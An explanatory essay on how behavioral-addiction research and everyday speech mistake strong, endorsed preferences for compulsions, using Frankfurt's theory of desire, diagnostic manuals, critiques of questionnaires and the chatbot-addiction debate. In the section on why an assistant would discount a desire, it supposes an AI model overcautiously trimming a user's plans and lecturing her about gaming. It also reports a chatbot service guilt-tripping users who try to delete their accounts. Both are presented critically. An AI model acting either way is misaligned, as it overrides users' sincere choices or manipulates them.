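# Overpathologizing Everyday Behavior and Mistaking Strong Preferences for Compulsions

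## What does it mean to mistake a strong preference for a compulsion?

Overpathologizing means treating behavior within the normal range as a symptom or a disorder. Psychologists raise this criticism mostly about behavioral addictions, which are proposed or recognized addictions to an activity, such as gambling or gaming, rather than to a substance. Researchers have proposed addictions to exercise, phones, social media, study and, more recently, chatbots, and critics reply that several of these proposals treat ordinary enthusiasm as illness. An AI assistant can make the same mistake without using clinical terms. If it discounts some of a user's desires as cravings the user would disown, it will sooner or later override a preference that is unusual but sincerely held.

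Suppose Ruth and Owen each play an online strategy game from eight in the evening until one in the morning every day, or 35 hours a week. Ruth has gladly arranged her life around the game. She took a job that starts at noon and gave up television, and most of her friends play in the same league. She would refuse a pill that removed her interest in the game. Owen has to be at work by eight. Most mornings he resolves not to play that night, but he plays anyway, and he would take the pill. The game company's log shows the same start times and session lengths for both of them, because the differences between them lie outside the game.

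Ruth and Owen are invented, but Griffiths (2009), in *The Role of Context in Online Gaming Excess and Addiction*, described two real gamers who were "behaviorally identical", each reporting up to 14 hours of play a day. Griffiths judged only one of them to be addicted, based on the negative consequences of the playing and its meaning in each gamer's life. In an LSE blog post retelling the cases, Griffiths put their play at up to 80 hours a week, more than double Ruth and Owen's hours. Two case studies with self-reported hours cannot show how common such pairs are, but they do show why a clinician might refuse to diagnose from hours alone. *Conceptual Issues Concerning Internet Addiction and Internet Gaming Disorder* notes that people with a gaming disorder tend to play a lot, but very few people who play a lot would meet the criteria for the disorder.

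Larger samples show a similar pattern. *New study finds gaming doesn’t rot your brain, but compulsive habits can* (Vivek, 2026) reports on 3,854 adolescents. Symptoms of compulsive gaming were associated with lower cognitive performance, while longer playing time was associated with slightly better results on several abilities. These correlations don't show what caused what. Still, if playing time and compulsion were measures of the same thing, they should both be associated with better performance or both with worse.

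### Wanting to want something

Ruth and Owen both want to play, but they differ in whether they want that desire to determine how they spend their evenings. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave this idea its best-known form in 1971, and lecture notes from Pomona College explain its terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as play, sleep or smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A person's will, in Frankfurt's sense, is the first-order desire that actually moves them to act.

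Frankfurt also describes a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel what they feel, including the craving, in order to understand them better. The doctor has a second-order desire, to crave the drug, but doesn't want to take it. When someone wants a particular desire to move them to act, and so to be their will, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. In his view, having second-order volitions is what makes a creature a person.

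Frankfurt then compares people who are addicted to the same drug. The unwilling addict craves it but wants to resist the craving. When he takes the drug anyway, he can meaningfully say that "a force other than his own" moved him. The willing addict craves the drug just as much and is delighted that he does. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* adds that if his craving ever faded, he would do whatever it took to get it back. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, never thinks to ask which of his desires he would like to act on.

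An endorsed preference is a desire that a person, on reflection, wants to have and to act on. A disowned desire is one that a person, on reflection, wants not to act on. Ruth's wish to play is an endorsed preference, and Owen's is a disowned desire. A third player might play the same 35 hours without ever having considered whether they want to have the desire or act on it, and until they consider it, there may be no fact about which label fits.

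The willing addict matters here for another reason. His craving would move him to take the drug whatever he thought of it, and so Frankfurt says that his will is not free. Yet Frankfurt also says that he takes the drug "freely and of his own free will", because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by. Being unable to stop is therefore one thing and disowning the desire is another. Suppose Ruth tried to give up the game for a month, out of curiosity, and failed. She might find that unsettling. But if she shrugged and went back to the league as gladly as before, her playing would still be an endorsed preference on Frankfurt's account. (Philosophers dispute whether second-order desires deserve this much authority.)

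### Four things that everyday speech merges

People who call themselves addicted to crosswords, or say they check the news compulsively, usually mean only that they do it a lot. Talking this way obscures the differences between four things.

A strong preference is a desire that outweighs serious competing desires. If Ruth turned down a promotion because it came with morning meetings, that would show how much the game matters to her, but not that she could not stop playing. Strong desires can still lead people to act badly by their own standards. The philosopher Hanna Pickard (2024) grants that a person with a strong craving may act rashly, break a past resolution or knowingly risk regret. But Pickard thinks that, however strong the craving, the person could probably still tell it apart from an irresistible one.

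Habit concerns how an action starts. Someone may sit down at the desk after dinner and open a game before deciding to. Psychologists call such behavior automatic, as opposed to behavior that a person directs with attention. A habit can serve a desire that the person endorses, a desire that the person disowns, or nothing that the person cares much about. Science Trends' *Is Addictive Behavior Compulsive?* summarizes a theory of drug addiction, put forward by Everitt and Robbins in 2005, in which drug-taking begins as a voluntary act, becomes habitual and ends as compulsive use. Even if the theory is right about drugs, it describes a route that some users take and gives no reason to regard every evening routine as a stage of an illness.

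When doctors call an activity an addiction, they mean partly that it does harm. The eleventh revision of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases (ICD-11) has a category for "disorders due to addictive behaviours". *Disorders due to addictive behaviours* (Find-A-Code, 2025) reproduces the definition, which covers clinically significant syndromes that develop out of "repetitive rewarding behaviours" and that go with distress or interfere with how the person functions. *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025) lists the requirements for a diagnosis of gaming disorder. The person has impaired control over playing, puts it ahead of other activities, and continues or escalates despite negative consequences. The pattern must cause significant distress or impairment, and it must generally have lasted twelve months, though six can be enough in severe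 cases. Frequent play without these features does not qualify, and cravings count only as supplementary evidence.

Ruth arguably shows one of these features, since the game comes ahead of most other things in her life. She does not show impaired control. A strict assessor might count the promotion she turned down as a negative consequence, though Ruth would disagree. Owen has impaired control by his own account. But a person can disown a desire without being ill, and whether Owen has a disorder depends on facts the story does not supply, such as whether he is close to losing his job or was just tired for a couple of months.

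In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), a compulsion is a repetitive act, such as washing, checking or counting, that a person feels driven to perform in response to an intrusive thought or according to rigid rules. The person does it to relieve anxiety or prevent some dreaded event, and seldom enjoys it. Someone who goes back eleven times to make sure the stove is off, for example, gets no pleasure from checking. ICD-11 defines addictive behaviors as ones that develop from rewarding activities, so even severe gaming disorder differs in kind from compulsive checking.

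Clinical terms do not separate these neatly. ICD-11 also contains a "compulsive sexual behavior disorder". Billieux, Fineberg and colleagues, in *Disorders Due to Addictive Behaviors and Impulse Control Disorders*, place it among the impulse control disorders, alongside kleptomania and pyromania, rather than with OCD or the addictive behaviors. Philosophers of addiction also have trouble with the word. A contributor to the University at Buffalo's *Savulescu and Foddy*, a discussion of one theory of addiction, avoids "compulsion" because "everyone now thinks it means the person literally cannot do otherwise". The broader sense of compulsion used from here on is a pull to act that persists against the person's settled judgment, whether or not the person could resist it with enough effort. Owen feels this kind of pull, while Ruth does not.

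### Which behavioral addictions the manuals recognize

The official diagnostic manuals list far fewer behavioral addictions than the research literature discusses. According to *Current Advances in Behavioral Addictions* (2024), a review in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, only one behavioral addiction, gambling disorder, has the status of a full diagnosis in DSM-5, the 2013 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*. DSM-5 lists internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs further research. ICD-11 recognizes both gambling disorder and gaming disorder. The review discusses compulsive sexual behavior, compulsive buying and problematic use of social media as further candidates. Exercise, phones, study and chatbots have no entry of their own in either manual's list of addictions, although ICD-11 has a residual code for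 "other specified" addictive behaviors.

The inclusion of gaming disorder in ICD-11 was contested. The World Health Assembly approved it in May 2019, after expert meetings involving 66 specialists from 25 countries. Musetti and colleagues report that most clinically oriented psychiatrists and psychologists supported the category, while opponents, many of them from media psychology, thought its scientific basis was too weak. The games industry also objected. The drafters considered the risk of overpathologizing. GCP.Network, a clinicians' network, explains that ICD-11 sets a high threshold so that intensive but healthy gaming is not diagnosed as a disorder. The contents list of the accompanying clinical manual, reproduced on drugsandalcohol.ie, also lists "hazardous" gambling and gaming separately from the disorders.

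The position in 2026 looks the same. Gaming disorder is still in the January 2026 version of ICD-11, according to Find-A-Code's *6C51 Gaming disorder* (2026). In May 2026 the American Psychiatric Association's *Gaming and Mental Health* (2026) still described internet gaming disorder as a condition for further research, and told parents that the problem "is not simply a person spending a lot of time gaming". The association had last changed DSM-5-TR, the revised text of its manual's fifth edition, in September 2025, according to its *Updates to DSM-5-TR Criteria and Text*. It also took public comments until the end of April 2026 on a proposal about autism.

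The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) announced five papers on what should replace the current manual. WBHM (2026), a public radio station in Alabama, reported that the association wants an online "living document" and has set no strict timeline. In October, the psychiatrist Mena Mirhom (2026) was still directing proposals to "the next iteration or update" in *Should Postpartum Psychosis Be Included in the DSM?*.

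Pressure to lengthen the lists continues. Xinhua's *Gaming, binge eating share traits with recognized addictions* (2026) covers a study that used almost 250 systematic reviews and meta-analyses to compare disorders on 75 factors, from personality traits to brain function. Gaming disorder was 98.9 percent similar to gambling disorder, and the researchers argued that better recognition of behavioral addictions would reduce stigma and get people help sooner. The figure may help decide whether gaming disorder belongs in the same family as gambling disorder, but it doesn't show whether a particular person who plays every night has either.

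### Why an assistant would discount a desire at all

The information a digital service has about its users is mostly a record of what they did. In Frankfurt's terms, that is a record of the will, the desires people acted on, and it leaves out which desires they wanted to act on. A service that gives people more of whatever they chose last time would offer Owen a tournament at half past midnight, and Owen would enter it. The service would then have encouraged a desire that Owen, by his own account, wants to resist.

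This case for discounting disowned desires does not depend on whether games are good for people. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, discussing Frankfurt's unwilling addict, describes his condition as an internal unfreedom that is "bad from his own point of view", so the standard is the addict's own. Likewise, if Owen tells an assistant at breakfast to refuse to help him play after ten, and it refuses at eleven, it is carrying out his instruction. Paternalism, by contrast, means interfering with or steering a person's choice for that person's own good, without consent. An assistant that has no instruction and guesses that Owen would want to be refused is somewhere between the two. If the guess is right, it has done roughly what he would have asked for, but if it makes the same guess about Ruth, it has interfered with her evening because of a desire to stop that she does not have.

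A false alarm, or false positive, means classifying an endorsed preference as a compulsion. For example, Ruth asks the assistant to plan a week's holiday around a tournament, and it leaves out half the matches and suggests that she think about her relationship with gaming. A miss, or false negative, means classifying a compulsion as an endorsed preference. For example, at a quarter to one Owen asks for an opening that will win him one more match, and the assistant, which has had the same request from Ruth many times, gives him one.

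Each of these is an error because of the person's own reflective view, and a medical diagnosis would not settle it. Even if Owen fell well short of gaming disorder, the late-night help would still be a miss, because he would still wish he had gone to bed. Reading the session log more carefully would not help the assistant either. Any fixed yes-or-no rule based only on the log will give the same answer for both players, so it will either raise a false alarm about Ruth or miss Owen.

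## How does a questionnaire turn a pastime into an addiction?

We can't tell Ruth from Owen by the game company's log, so the obvious next step is to ask them. Psychologists have written many short questionnaires for this purpose, and published rates of addiction to phones or social media usually come from them. But many of these questionnaires consist largely of questions about enthusiasm, so someone like Ruth can score as high as someone like Owen.

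*Are we overpathologizing everyday life?* (Billieux, Schimmenti and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known version of this complaint. Billieux and colleagues argued that the usual research methods could generate an unlimited list of "new" behavioral addictions, and called those methods atheoretical and confirmatory. Atheoretical research starts without any account of why people overdo an activity. In confirmatory research, researchers assume that the activity can be an addiction and then reword the criteria for substance addiction to measure it. Billieux and colleagues also worried that if researchers kept treating daily life as illness, people would stop taking any behavioral addiction seriously. There was already a lot of this research. Loscalzo, Giannini and Rice (2022), in *Obsessive-Compulsive Related Disorders*, cite a count of 2,563 papers on behavioral addictions in 2013 alone.

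### From a hobby to a prevalence figure

Researchers usually start with anecdotes about people who seem to overdo an activity and get irritable without it. They take this as the first sign of an addiction, then write a questionnaire. In *The Pitfalls of Recycling Substance-Use Disorder Criteria to Diagnose Behavioral Addictions*, Flayelle, Schimmenti and colleagues call this step "mere syntactical transposition", meaning that the researchers keep the sentences about a drug and replace its name with that of the activity.

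Some criteria for substance addiction stop making sense when applied to a pastime. A drinker with tolerance needs more alcohol to get the same effect. Flayelle and colleagues found a version for internet overuse that defined tolerance as a need for "better computer equipment, more software or more hours of use". A photographer who keeps buying lenses would meet the same criterion if it were applied to photography.

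The researchers then recruit people to fill in the questionnaire, often volunteers from the internet. One team validated a scale for addiction to mukbang, broadcasts in which a host eats very large meals while chatting with viewers. Flayelle and colleagues point out that 43.2 percent of the participants did not watch mukbang daily, and another 41.9 percent watched for less than an hour a day. The team therefore had few heavy viewers with whom to test whether the scale distinguished devoted fans from people in trouble.

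Researchers then test whether high scorers on the new scale are more often depressed, anxious or impulsive than other people, as people with drug addictions are. They usually are, and Loscalzo and colleagues, following Billieux, think this is almost inevitable when the items come from the addiction framework. For example, the Bergen Facebook Addiction Scale has an item about using Facebook to reduce feelings of guilt, anxiety, helplessness and depression. Anyone who says yes has already reported some distress, so the scale would correlate with a depression questionnaire even if Facebook had never harmed anybody.

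Last, the researchers choose a cutoff and report the share of people above it. This cutoff can be arbitrary. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* defined a high score as one at or above the 75th percentile of its own sample, so about a quarter of the sample had to score high. If everyone in the sample halved their use of AI and the cutoff were recalculated in the same way, about a quarter would still score high. The paper does say that a high score does not indicate clinical addiction, although the scale's name includes the word "addiction".

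Nobody following this procedure has to find out why a person does the activity so much. Flayelle and colleagues retell the case of a young woman who seemed to be addicted to her mobile phone. She could not control her use of it, and it was damaging her work and relationships. It turned out that she was repeatedly trying to reach her boyfriend for reassurance when she was acutely distressed. A standard addiction treatment would have focused on her phone use, but her therapists thought she needed help with her emotions and her dependence on him. In a commentary on the Billieux article, Brevers and Noel (2015) suggested that most addicted people may keep going because the behavior does something for them psychologically, while a sizable minority have a profound disturbance of basic learning that makes their actions compulsive.

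### Study, tango and tanning

Flayelle and colleagues list addictions that researchers have proposed in this way, including addictions to studying, dancing, tanning, taking selfies, being in love and using Tinder. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

Researchers measure study addiction with the Bergen Study Addiction Scale. According to *Studyholism Inventory (SI-10)*, it has seven items, one for each supposed component of addiction, and students rate how often each thing happened to them in the past year. A happy medical student in an exam year could truthfully answer "often" to several of them. Loscalzo and Giannini agree that some students study in a way that hurts them, but they think the problem looks more like an obsession than an addiction. Their inventory scores "studyholism", which includes feeling anxious about study-related issues, separately from "study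 engagement", which includes being motivated by a desire for good grades.

In *Argentine tango*, Targhetta and colleagues (2013) adapted criteria for substance dependence to tango dancers. The dancers reported craving before they danced, pleasure or relief while dancing, a need to dance for longer, and physical withdrawal symptoms when they stopped. The researchers concluded that dependence on tango could exist. But scores for negative effects were rather low, though twice as high in the "dependent" dancers as in the others, so many of the dependent dancers may simply have loved tango.

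Tanning is the hardest of the three to dismiss, because it causes skin cancer. Griffiths (2019), in *The evolution of the 'components model of addiction'*, points to dozens of studies over 15 years, and to a tanning scale that Griffiths and coauthors tested on more than 23,500 people. But an activity can be dangerous without being compulsive. Mountaineering can be fatal, yet few mountaineers wish they did not want to climb. Some researchers who accept behavioral addictions in general also doubt this one. *Natural course of behavioral addictions* describes tanning, love and shoplifting addictions as "highly speculative".

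### What a contented player would answer

Many of these scales rest on Griffiths's 2005 components model of addiction, which has six components: salience, tolerance, mood modification, relapse, withdrawal and conflict. The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale has one item for each. *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* (Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) calls it the most popular measure of problematic social media use, with 2,425 citations.

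The table below rewords the six items for Ruth and Owen's game. The players and their answers are invented. The answers run from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often).

| Component | Item, reworded for the game | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience: the activity dominates the person's thoughts and behavior | How often do you think about the game or plan when to play? | 5 | 2 |
| Tolerance: the person needs more of it for the same effect | How often do you feel an urge to play more and more? | 4 | 2 |
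| Mood modification: the activity changes how the person feels | How often do you play to forget about personal problems? | 3 | 2 |
| Relapse: the person slides back after cutting down | How often have you tried to cut down and failed? | 1 | 5 |
| Withdrawal: the person feels bad without it | How often are you restless or troubled when you can't play? | 3 | 2 |
| Conflict: the activity damages relationships, work or peace of mind | How often has playing harmed your job or studies? | 1 | 4 |
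| Total | | 17 | 17 |

Ruth thinks about league matches all day and would welcome a longer season. She sometimes plays to get over a bad afternoon, and she paces around the flat if the servers go down on a match night. She has never tried to cut down. Owen has tried to cut down most days this year. Because he wants to play less, he reports little urge to play more, and he is mainly relieved when the servers go down.

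Ruth and Owen have identical totals, and applying a cutoff makes the problem worse. *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)* (Satchell, Fido and colleagues, 2020) describes two rules that Andreassen and colleagues proposed in 2012 for the Facebook version of the scale. Under the lenient rule, a person is addicted if they score 3 or more on at least four of the six items. The strict rule requires 3 or more on all six. The lenient rule wrongly classifies Ruth as addicted and misses Owen's addiction, while the strict rule classifies neither as addicted.

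Griffiths replies that the components model has always required all six components, so a player who reports no conflict and no relapse does not have an addiction. Griffiths wrote in 2005 that "healthy enthusiasms add to life whereas addictions take away from it", and doubts that any researcher in the field would disagree. On this view, the problem is how other people have worded their questionnaire items. In the model, salience includes distorted thinking, cravings and a decline in social behavior, but many scales measure it only by whether the person thinks about the activity a lot.

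This is a fair defense of the model but a weaker defense of the research that uses it, because participants answer the items and never see the definitions behind them. Requiring all six components also has a drawback. It prevents Ruth from being wrongly classified as addicted, but it also excludes Owen, because he feels fine on the nights when he can't play.

Griffiths also defends the confirmatory approach itself. Griffiths thinks that if addictions are to form one category, their similarities must be what unites them, and suspects that critics reject the approach because doing so lets them classify almost any behavior as a non-addiction. Griffiths acknowledges having coauthored nearly all the studies that Billieux and colleagues had picked out as doubtful in a later paper. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* (2026) takes a similar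 view, but it concedes that the field lacks rigorous studies that follow people over time to see whether their problems last and impair their lives. Arguments from similarity are also somewhat circular, because if researchers copy a gaming questionnaire from a substance questionnaire, the two conditions will look alike in the results partly because of the copying.

### Addicted to seeing friends

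Satchell and colleagues tested the procedure on spending time with friends, which nobody considers an illness. They took 37 items from four published scales of Facebook and social media use and replaced the references to Facebook or social media with "spending time with friends", adjusting the wording where necessary. They registered their analysis plan in advance, recruited through 11 British universities and got complete answers from 807 people.

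The questionnaire did well by the customary standards, and its results would have given a researcher the usual evidence for proposing friend addiction. When 313 of the participants filled it in again about four weeks later, their scores on its three subscales correlated with their earlier ones at between 0.72 and 0.86. High scorers spent more time with friends and took more risks with their health, and people who turned to friends to manage their moods tended to be more neurotic (a correlation of 0.34).

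Participants answered each item on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), where 3 meant "neither agree nor disagree". Following the 2012 precedent, Satchell and colleagues counted 3 as a point toward addiction. Their lenient rule, which required 3 or more on at least 19 of the 37 items, classified 558 people (69 percent) as addicted to their friends. The average participant scored 3 or more on about 22 items. The strict rule, which required 3 or more on every item, classified only five people (0.62 percent) as addicted.

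The choice of rule therefore changed the number of people classified as addicts by a factor of more than a hundred. Neither rule is a sensible test. Someone who ticked "neither agree nor disagree" 37 times would count as an addict under both rules without agreeing with a single item. Under the strict rule, a person whose friendships had wrecked their marriage and career could avoid the label by disagreeing with one item about boredom.

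The item averages show where the 69 percent came from. "My friends know a lot about me" averaged 3.88, and feeling connected to other people when with friends averaged 3.75. The item about friends harming the person's job or studies averaged 1.97, and the one about arguments 1.83. One group of 20 items mostly covers thinking about friends, missing them and seeing them when bored. A participant could be classified as an addict on those items alone, without reporting that friendship had disrupted anything.

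Satchell and colleagues describe their study as satire, and it has some limits as an argument about real social media scales. The Bergen scales ask how often something happens, so a 3 on them means "sometimes", which is a stronger admission than "neither agree nor disagree". The method also doesn't find widespread addiction in every hobby. Satchell and colleagues cite a similar study by Calvo and colleagues (2018), in which regular players of Star Wars card and miniature games did not score as addicted. The kind of questionnaire that wrongly labels people as addicted to their friends might still pick up some people who have real trouble with social media, but it can't separate them from everyone else it picks up.

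### Core and peripheral criteria

One possible fix is to stop adding all the items together. In research on computer use and video games that led to a 2007 paper, Charlton and Danforth found that some of the components used to measure addiction measured engagement instead. Later researchers call these peripheral criteria, and the ones that did measure addiction core criteria. Peripheral criteria, such as salience and tolerance, also fit healthy enthusiasm, while core criteria, such as conflict and relapse, point to a problem. In the table above, Ruth scores 9 on the two peripheral items and 2 on conflict and relapse, while Owen scores 4 and 9.

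Mood modification is harder to classify as a core or peripheral criterion. Early work treated the buzz people get from an activity as peripheral. Most short scales, though, ask only about escaping bad feelings, which several recent studies count among the core criteria. But in a 2021 study that Flayelle and colleagues describe, an international panel of experts on gaming disorder saw little clinical value in playing to escape a mood or in tolerance. The panel rated loss of control, continued play despite harm, and conflict as accurate signs of the disorder.

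Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues tested the distinction on 2,761 pupils, nearly all of them adolescents, at schools in Valencia and Madrid. The pupils completed two social media scales, the six-item Bergen scale and the nine-item Social Media Disorder Scale, along with measures of depression, anxiety, loneliness, life satisfaction and self-esteem. The researchers first checked whether one underlying factor could explain the answers, as it should if every item measured addiction. They compared this with a two-factor model, in which one factor explained the salience and tolerance items and the other explained the rest.

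On both scales, a model with two quantities fit the answers better than a model with one. The researchers measured fit on an index where 1 is perfect, and they counted anything above 0.95 as excellent. The index rose from 0.961 to 0.990 for the Bergen scale and from 0.917 to 0.930 for the other scale, where it stayed below 0.95. These gains are modest, and the single-quantity model was already acceptable for the Bergen scale by this index, which is probably why earlier researchers were satisfied with it.

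Pupils with higher core scores were more depressed, anxious and lonely, and had lower life satisfaction and self-esteem. Peripheral scores, which measure how much pupils think about social media and want more of it, had the opposite association with all five. A total score adds the two groups of items together, even though they have opposite associations with well-being.

The researchers put both scores into the same statistical model, so each association holds the other score constant. If two pupils report the same amount of conflict and the same failed attempts to cut down, the model predicts that the keener one will be somewhat happier. This doesn't mean that keen pupils are happier overall, because keenness and trouble often go together, and a pupil with a lot of both may be doing badly. In a sample this large, even a weak association would be statistically significant, so the direction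 of these results matters more than their significance.

The study was also cross-sectional, meaning the pupils answered everything at one time. Conflict over social media may make teenagers depressed, or depressed teenagers may retreat to their phones and then argue with their parents about it. The result for peripheral criteria may be favorable simply because teenagers with many friends have more reason to think about their messages. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues add that two items are very few for measuring anything, and that all the pupils came from Spanish schools. Earlier results were mixed. Some studies found no link between peripheral criteria and psychological symptoms, but one study of Facebook users found that peripheral and core criteria had similar associations with stress and anxiety.

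Still, the two groups of items are worth separating even if enthusiasm isn't good for people, because it is a poor sign of a problem. Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues recommend dropping salience and tolerance from assessments of addiction and calling them engagement indicators. They note that ICD-11's definition of gaming disorder has no direct equivalent of either, although its requirement that gaming take priority over other activities comes close to salience.

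### The dispute over "ChatGPT addiction"

The same argument now extends to chatbots. By early 2025, researchers had developed at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all based on the criteria for substance use disorders. In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) objected that nobody had shown that such an addiction exists. They wrote that before calling a behavior an addiction, researchers need convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and functional impairment (substantial damage to health, work, study or relationships), and they did not find such evidence in existing studies of chatbots. They compared the alarm to earlier panics about new technologies and warned that it could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

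Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, replied that leaving real problems undiagnosed also harms people. They collected Reddit posts and comments from 14 forums and kept 334 in which users described their own addictive use of chatbots. Most of the entries they could classify involved long role-playing stories or emotional attachment to a chatbot companion, and a few involved endless question-asking. Among the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, salience was the most common, at 55 percent, while conflict appeared in 32 percent and relapse in 23 percent.

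The largest count is for salience, a peripheral criterion, so it is the weakest evidence against the critics. The 63 entries about conflict with other parts of life and the 45 about failing to cut down are stronger evidence. One user had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats and still couldn't stop. Another spent whole days writing prompts and reading about their characters, and was neglecting schoolwork. These people sound like Owen, and a rule against pathologizing everyday behavior should not be a reason to turn them away.

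But the study can't show how common such people are, because Shen and colleagues searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked" and kept only the posts whose writers said they had the problem. No clinician assessed the writers. The researchers had also taken their list of symptoms partly from Griffiths's components before they sorted the posts, so the match between the two is not surprising. They did not find tolerance in the usual sense of needing more time. They suggest that it may take a different form with chatbots, such as opening more conversations or using the chatbot for a wider range of tasks. This resembles the reasoning that Flayelle and colleagues describe, since people also find more uses for any good tool without being addicted to it.

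UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), which Shen presented at a conference in April 2026, emphasized that chatbot design could be partly to blame. One of the paper's examples is a message from the role-playing service Character.AI warning users who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". A user who gives up on leaving at that point may have a compulsion, or may just have been persuaded by an effective sales technique. A questionnaire item about failed attempts to quit would record both the same way.

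Some researchers have tried to study heavy use of generative AI without first settling on a name for it. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) does not assume that such use is an addiction and provisionally calls it "problematic use". Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reviews the evidence without presenting the condition as an established diagnosis. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review, reports that many other researchers still borrow the criteria for addiction.

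The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux would accept an addiction to chatbots if someone demonstrated impaired control and real damage, and Shen and colleagues agree that researchers should not pathologize ordinary use. A loose label can also hurt the people it is supposed to help. "AI psychosis" is a popular name for delusions and other breakdowns that follow intensive chatbot use. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) argues that if the public applies the name to experiences clinicians would not call pathological, attention moves away from the people whose work and relationships have fallen apart.

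## How many enthusiasts have a lasting problem, and what does a wrong label do?

In the satire about friend addiction, a stricter rule cut the number of "addicts" from 558 to five. Researchers who use the real social media scales choose between the same kinds of rule. For *Heterogeneity of Prevalence of Social Media Addiction Across Multiple Classification Schemes*, Cheng, Ebrahimi and Luk (2022) gave the six-item Bergen scale to 573 social media users in the United Kingdom and 474 in the United States. They then counted the addicted users under each of four rules common in the literature.

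Two of these are the lenient and strict rules that Andreassen and colleagues proposed in 2012. The other two work the same way but count only answers of 4 or more as symptoms.

| Rule | UK users (573) | US users (474) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more on at least four items | 86 (15%) | 52 (11%) |
| 3 or more on all six items | 29 (5.1%) | 12 (2.5%) |
| 4 or more on at least four items | 23 (4%) | 12 (2.5%) |
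| 4 or more on all six items | 4 (0.7%) | 1 (0.2%) |

So the same British answers can show that one user in seven is addicted, or one in 143.

The figures fall steeply because one low answer excludes someone when all six symptoms are required. Suppose 30 percent of people score 3 or more on each item, and their answers to different items are unrelated. About 7 percent of people would have at least four symptoms, but only 0.07 percent would have all six. In practice, people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others, so the drop is smaller. In the British sample, requiring all six symptoms cut the count from 86 to 29. Raising the cutoff for each symptom to 4 had a similar effect, and making both changes left four people.

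Cheng and colleagues judged the rules using latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. It produced low-risk, at-risk and high-risk groups, with 68 British users in the last. The most lenient rule picked out about 94 percent of those 68, although about a quarter of the people it flagged came from outside the group. The strictest rule picked out four of the 68, or 6 percent. (The paper's table gives 6 percent as the share of flagged people who belong to the group, but judging by the counts, the columns for the two measures were probably swapped.) Cheng and colleagues therefore prefer the lenient rule.

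That comparison has a weakness, because the groups are based on the same six answers as the rules. The American high-risk group averaged above 3 on salience, tolerance, mood modification and withdrawal, but not on relapse or conflict. Ruth scored 3 or more on only the first four, so she would fit the high-risk profile. Owen would not, because his only high scores are for relapse and conflict.

Other scales have the same problem. For the Social Media Disorder Scale, *Associations of bullying victimization with problematic internet gaming* uses a cutoff of five symptoms out of nine, while *Social development level, digital literacy, problematic social network use* uses six. *Social media addiction*, a paper on attachment style and mental distress, cites a meta-analysis by Cheng and others that found prevalence estimates from 0 to 82 percent. The average was 5, 13 or 25 percent, depending on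 how strict the classification was.

### Feeling addicted to Instagram

Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) summarizes a study in which the psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood asked Instagram users whether they were addicted to the app and also measured their symptoms. Their first sample was an approximately representative group of 380 American users with an average age of 44. Eighteen percent at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, and 5 percent agreed substantially. Only about 2 percent had symptoms that indicated a risk of addiction.

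Net Influencer's *Most Instagram users overestimate their addiction to social media, study finds* explains the 2 percent figure. Anderson and Wood used an Instagram version of the Bergen scale and set the cutoff at 24 points out of 30, which nine people reached. Twenty percent reported thinking about Instagram often or very often, the most common symptom. Only 6 percent reported frequent conflict with the rest of their lives, and 4 percent frequent withdrawal. Forty-nine percent described their use as habitual. Anderson and Wood concluded that most people who feel addicted have a habit rather than an addiction.

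The gap between 18 and 2 percent partly reflects the choice of cutoff. A person must average 4 per item to reach 24 points, and Owen, with 17, would fall well short. In Cheng and colleagues' American sample, which had almost the same average age, 11 percent met their most lenient rule. The two studies used different versions of the scale, but a researcher who preferred that rule might have reported a much smaller gap. The people who called themselves addicted also had some basis for the word, since withdrawal, conflict and failure to cut down were more strongly correlated with feeling addicted than with feeling that one had a habit.

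People use the word "addicted" loosely. In *Exploring the psychological dynamics of intensive smartphone use among university students*, one student claimed to be addicted to their smartphone because they were "constantly worried about keeping it charged". The researchers warn against treating such descriptions as evidence of a disorder.

Anderson and Wood suspected that the news media had taught people to describe themselves this way. They searched American news coverage from November 2021 to November 2024 and found 4,383 articles containing the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 containing "social media habit". Coverage of addiction peaked around lawsuits against Meta, Instagram's owner, and after a warning from the US Surgeon General in 2023. The counts show which phrase journalists prefer, but not whether readers learned it from them. Journalists might also write about habits without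 using the exact phrase "social media habit". People who look up the subject are also likely to find the same language. *Searching for Social Media Addiction* examined 23 leading websites. All 23 described symptoms or effects, but only nine mentioned that experts dispute the label.

### What changed when people thought about addiction

Anderson and Wood then ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned 824 daily Instagram users to two groups. One group read about the Surgeon General's warning that frequent, excessive social media use is addictive and can harm mental health. They reflected on their own use in that light and then answered questions about it. The other group answered the questions before doing the reflection task.

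People who had thought about addiction first rated themselves more addicted (4.15 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.42 in the other group). They felt less in control of their use and blamed both themselves and the platform more. They also wanted more strongly to cut back, according to Nautilus' *You’re Probably Not Addicted to Social Media* (2025).

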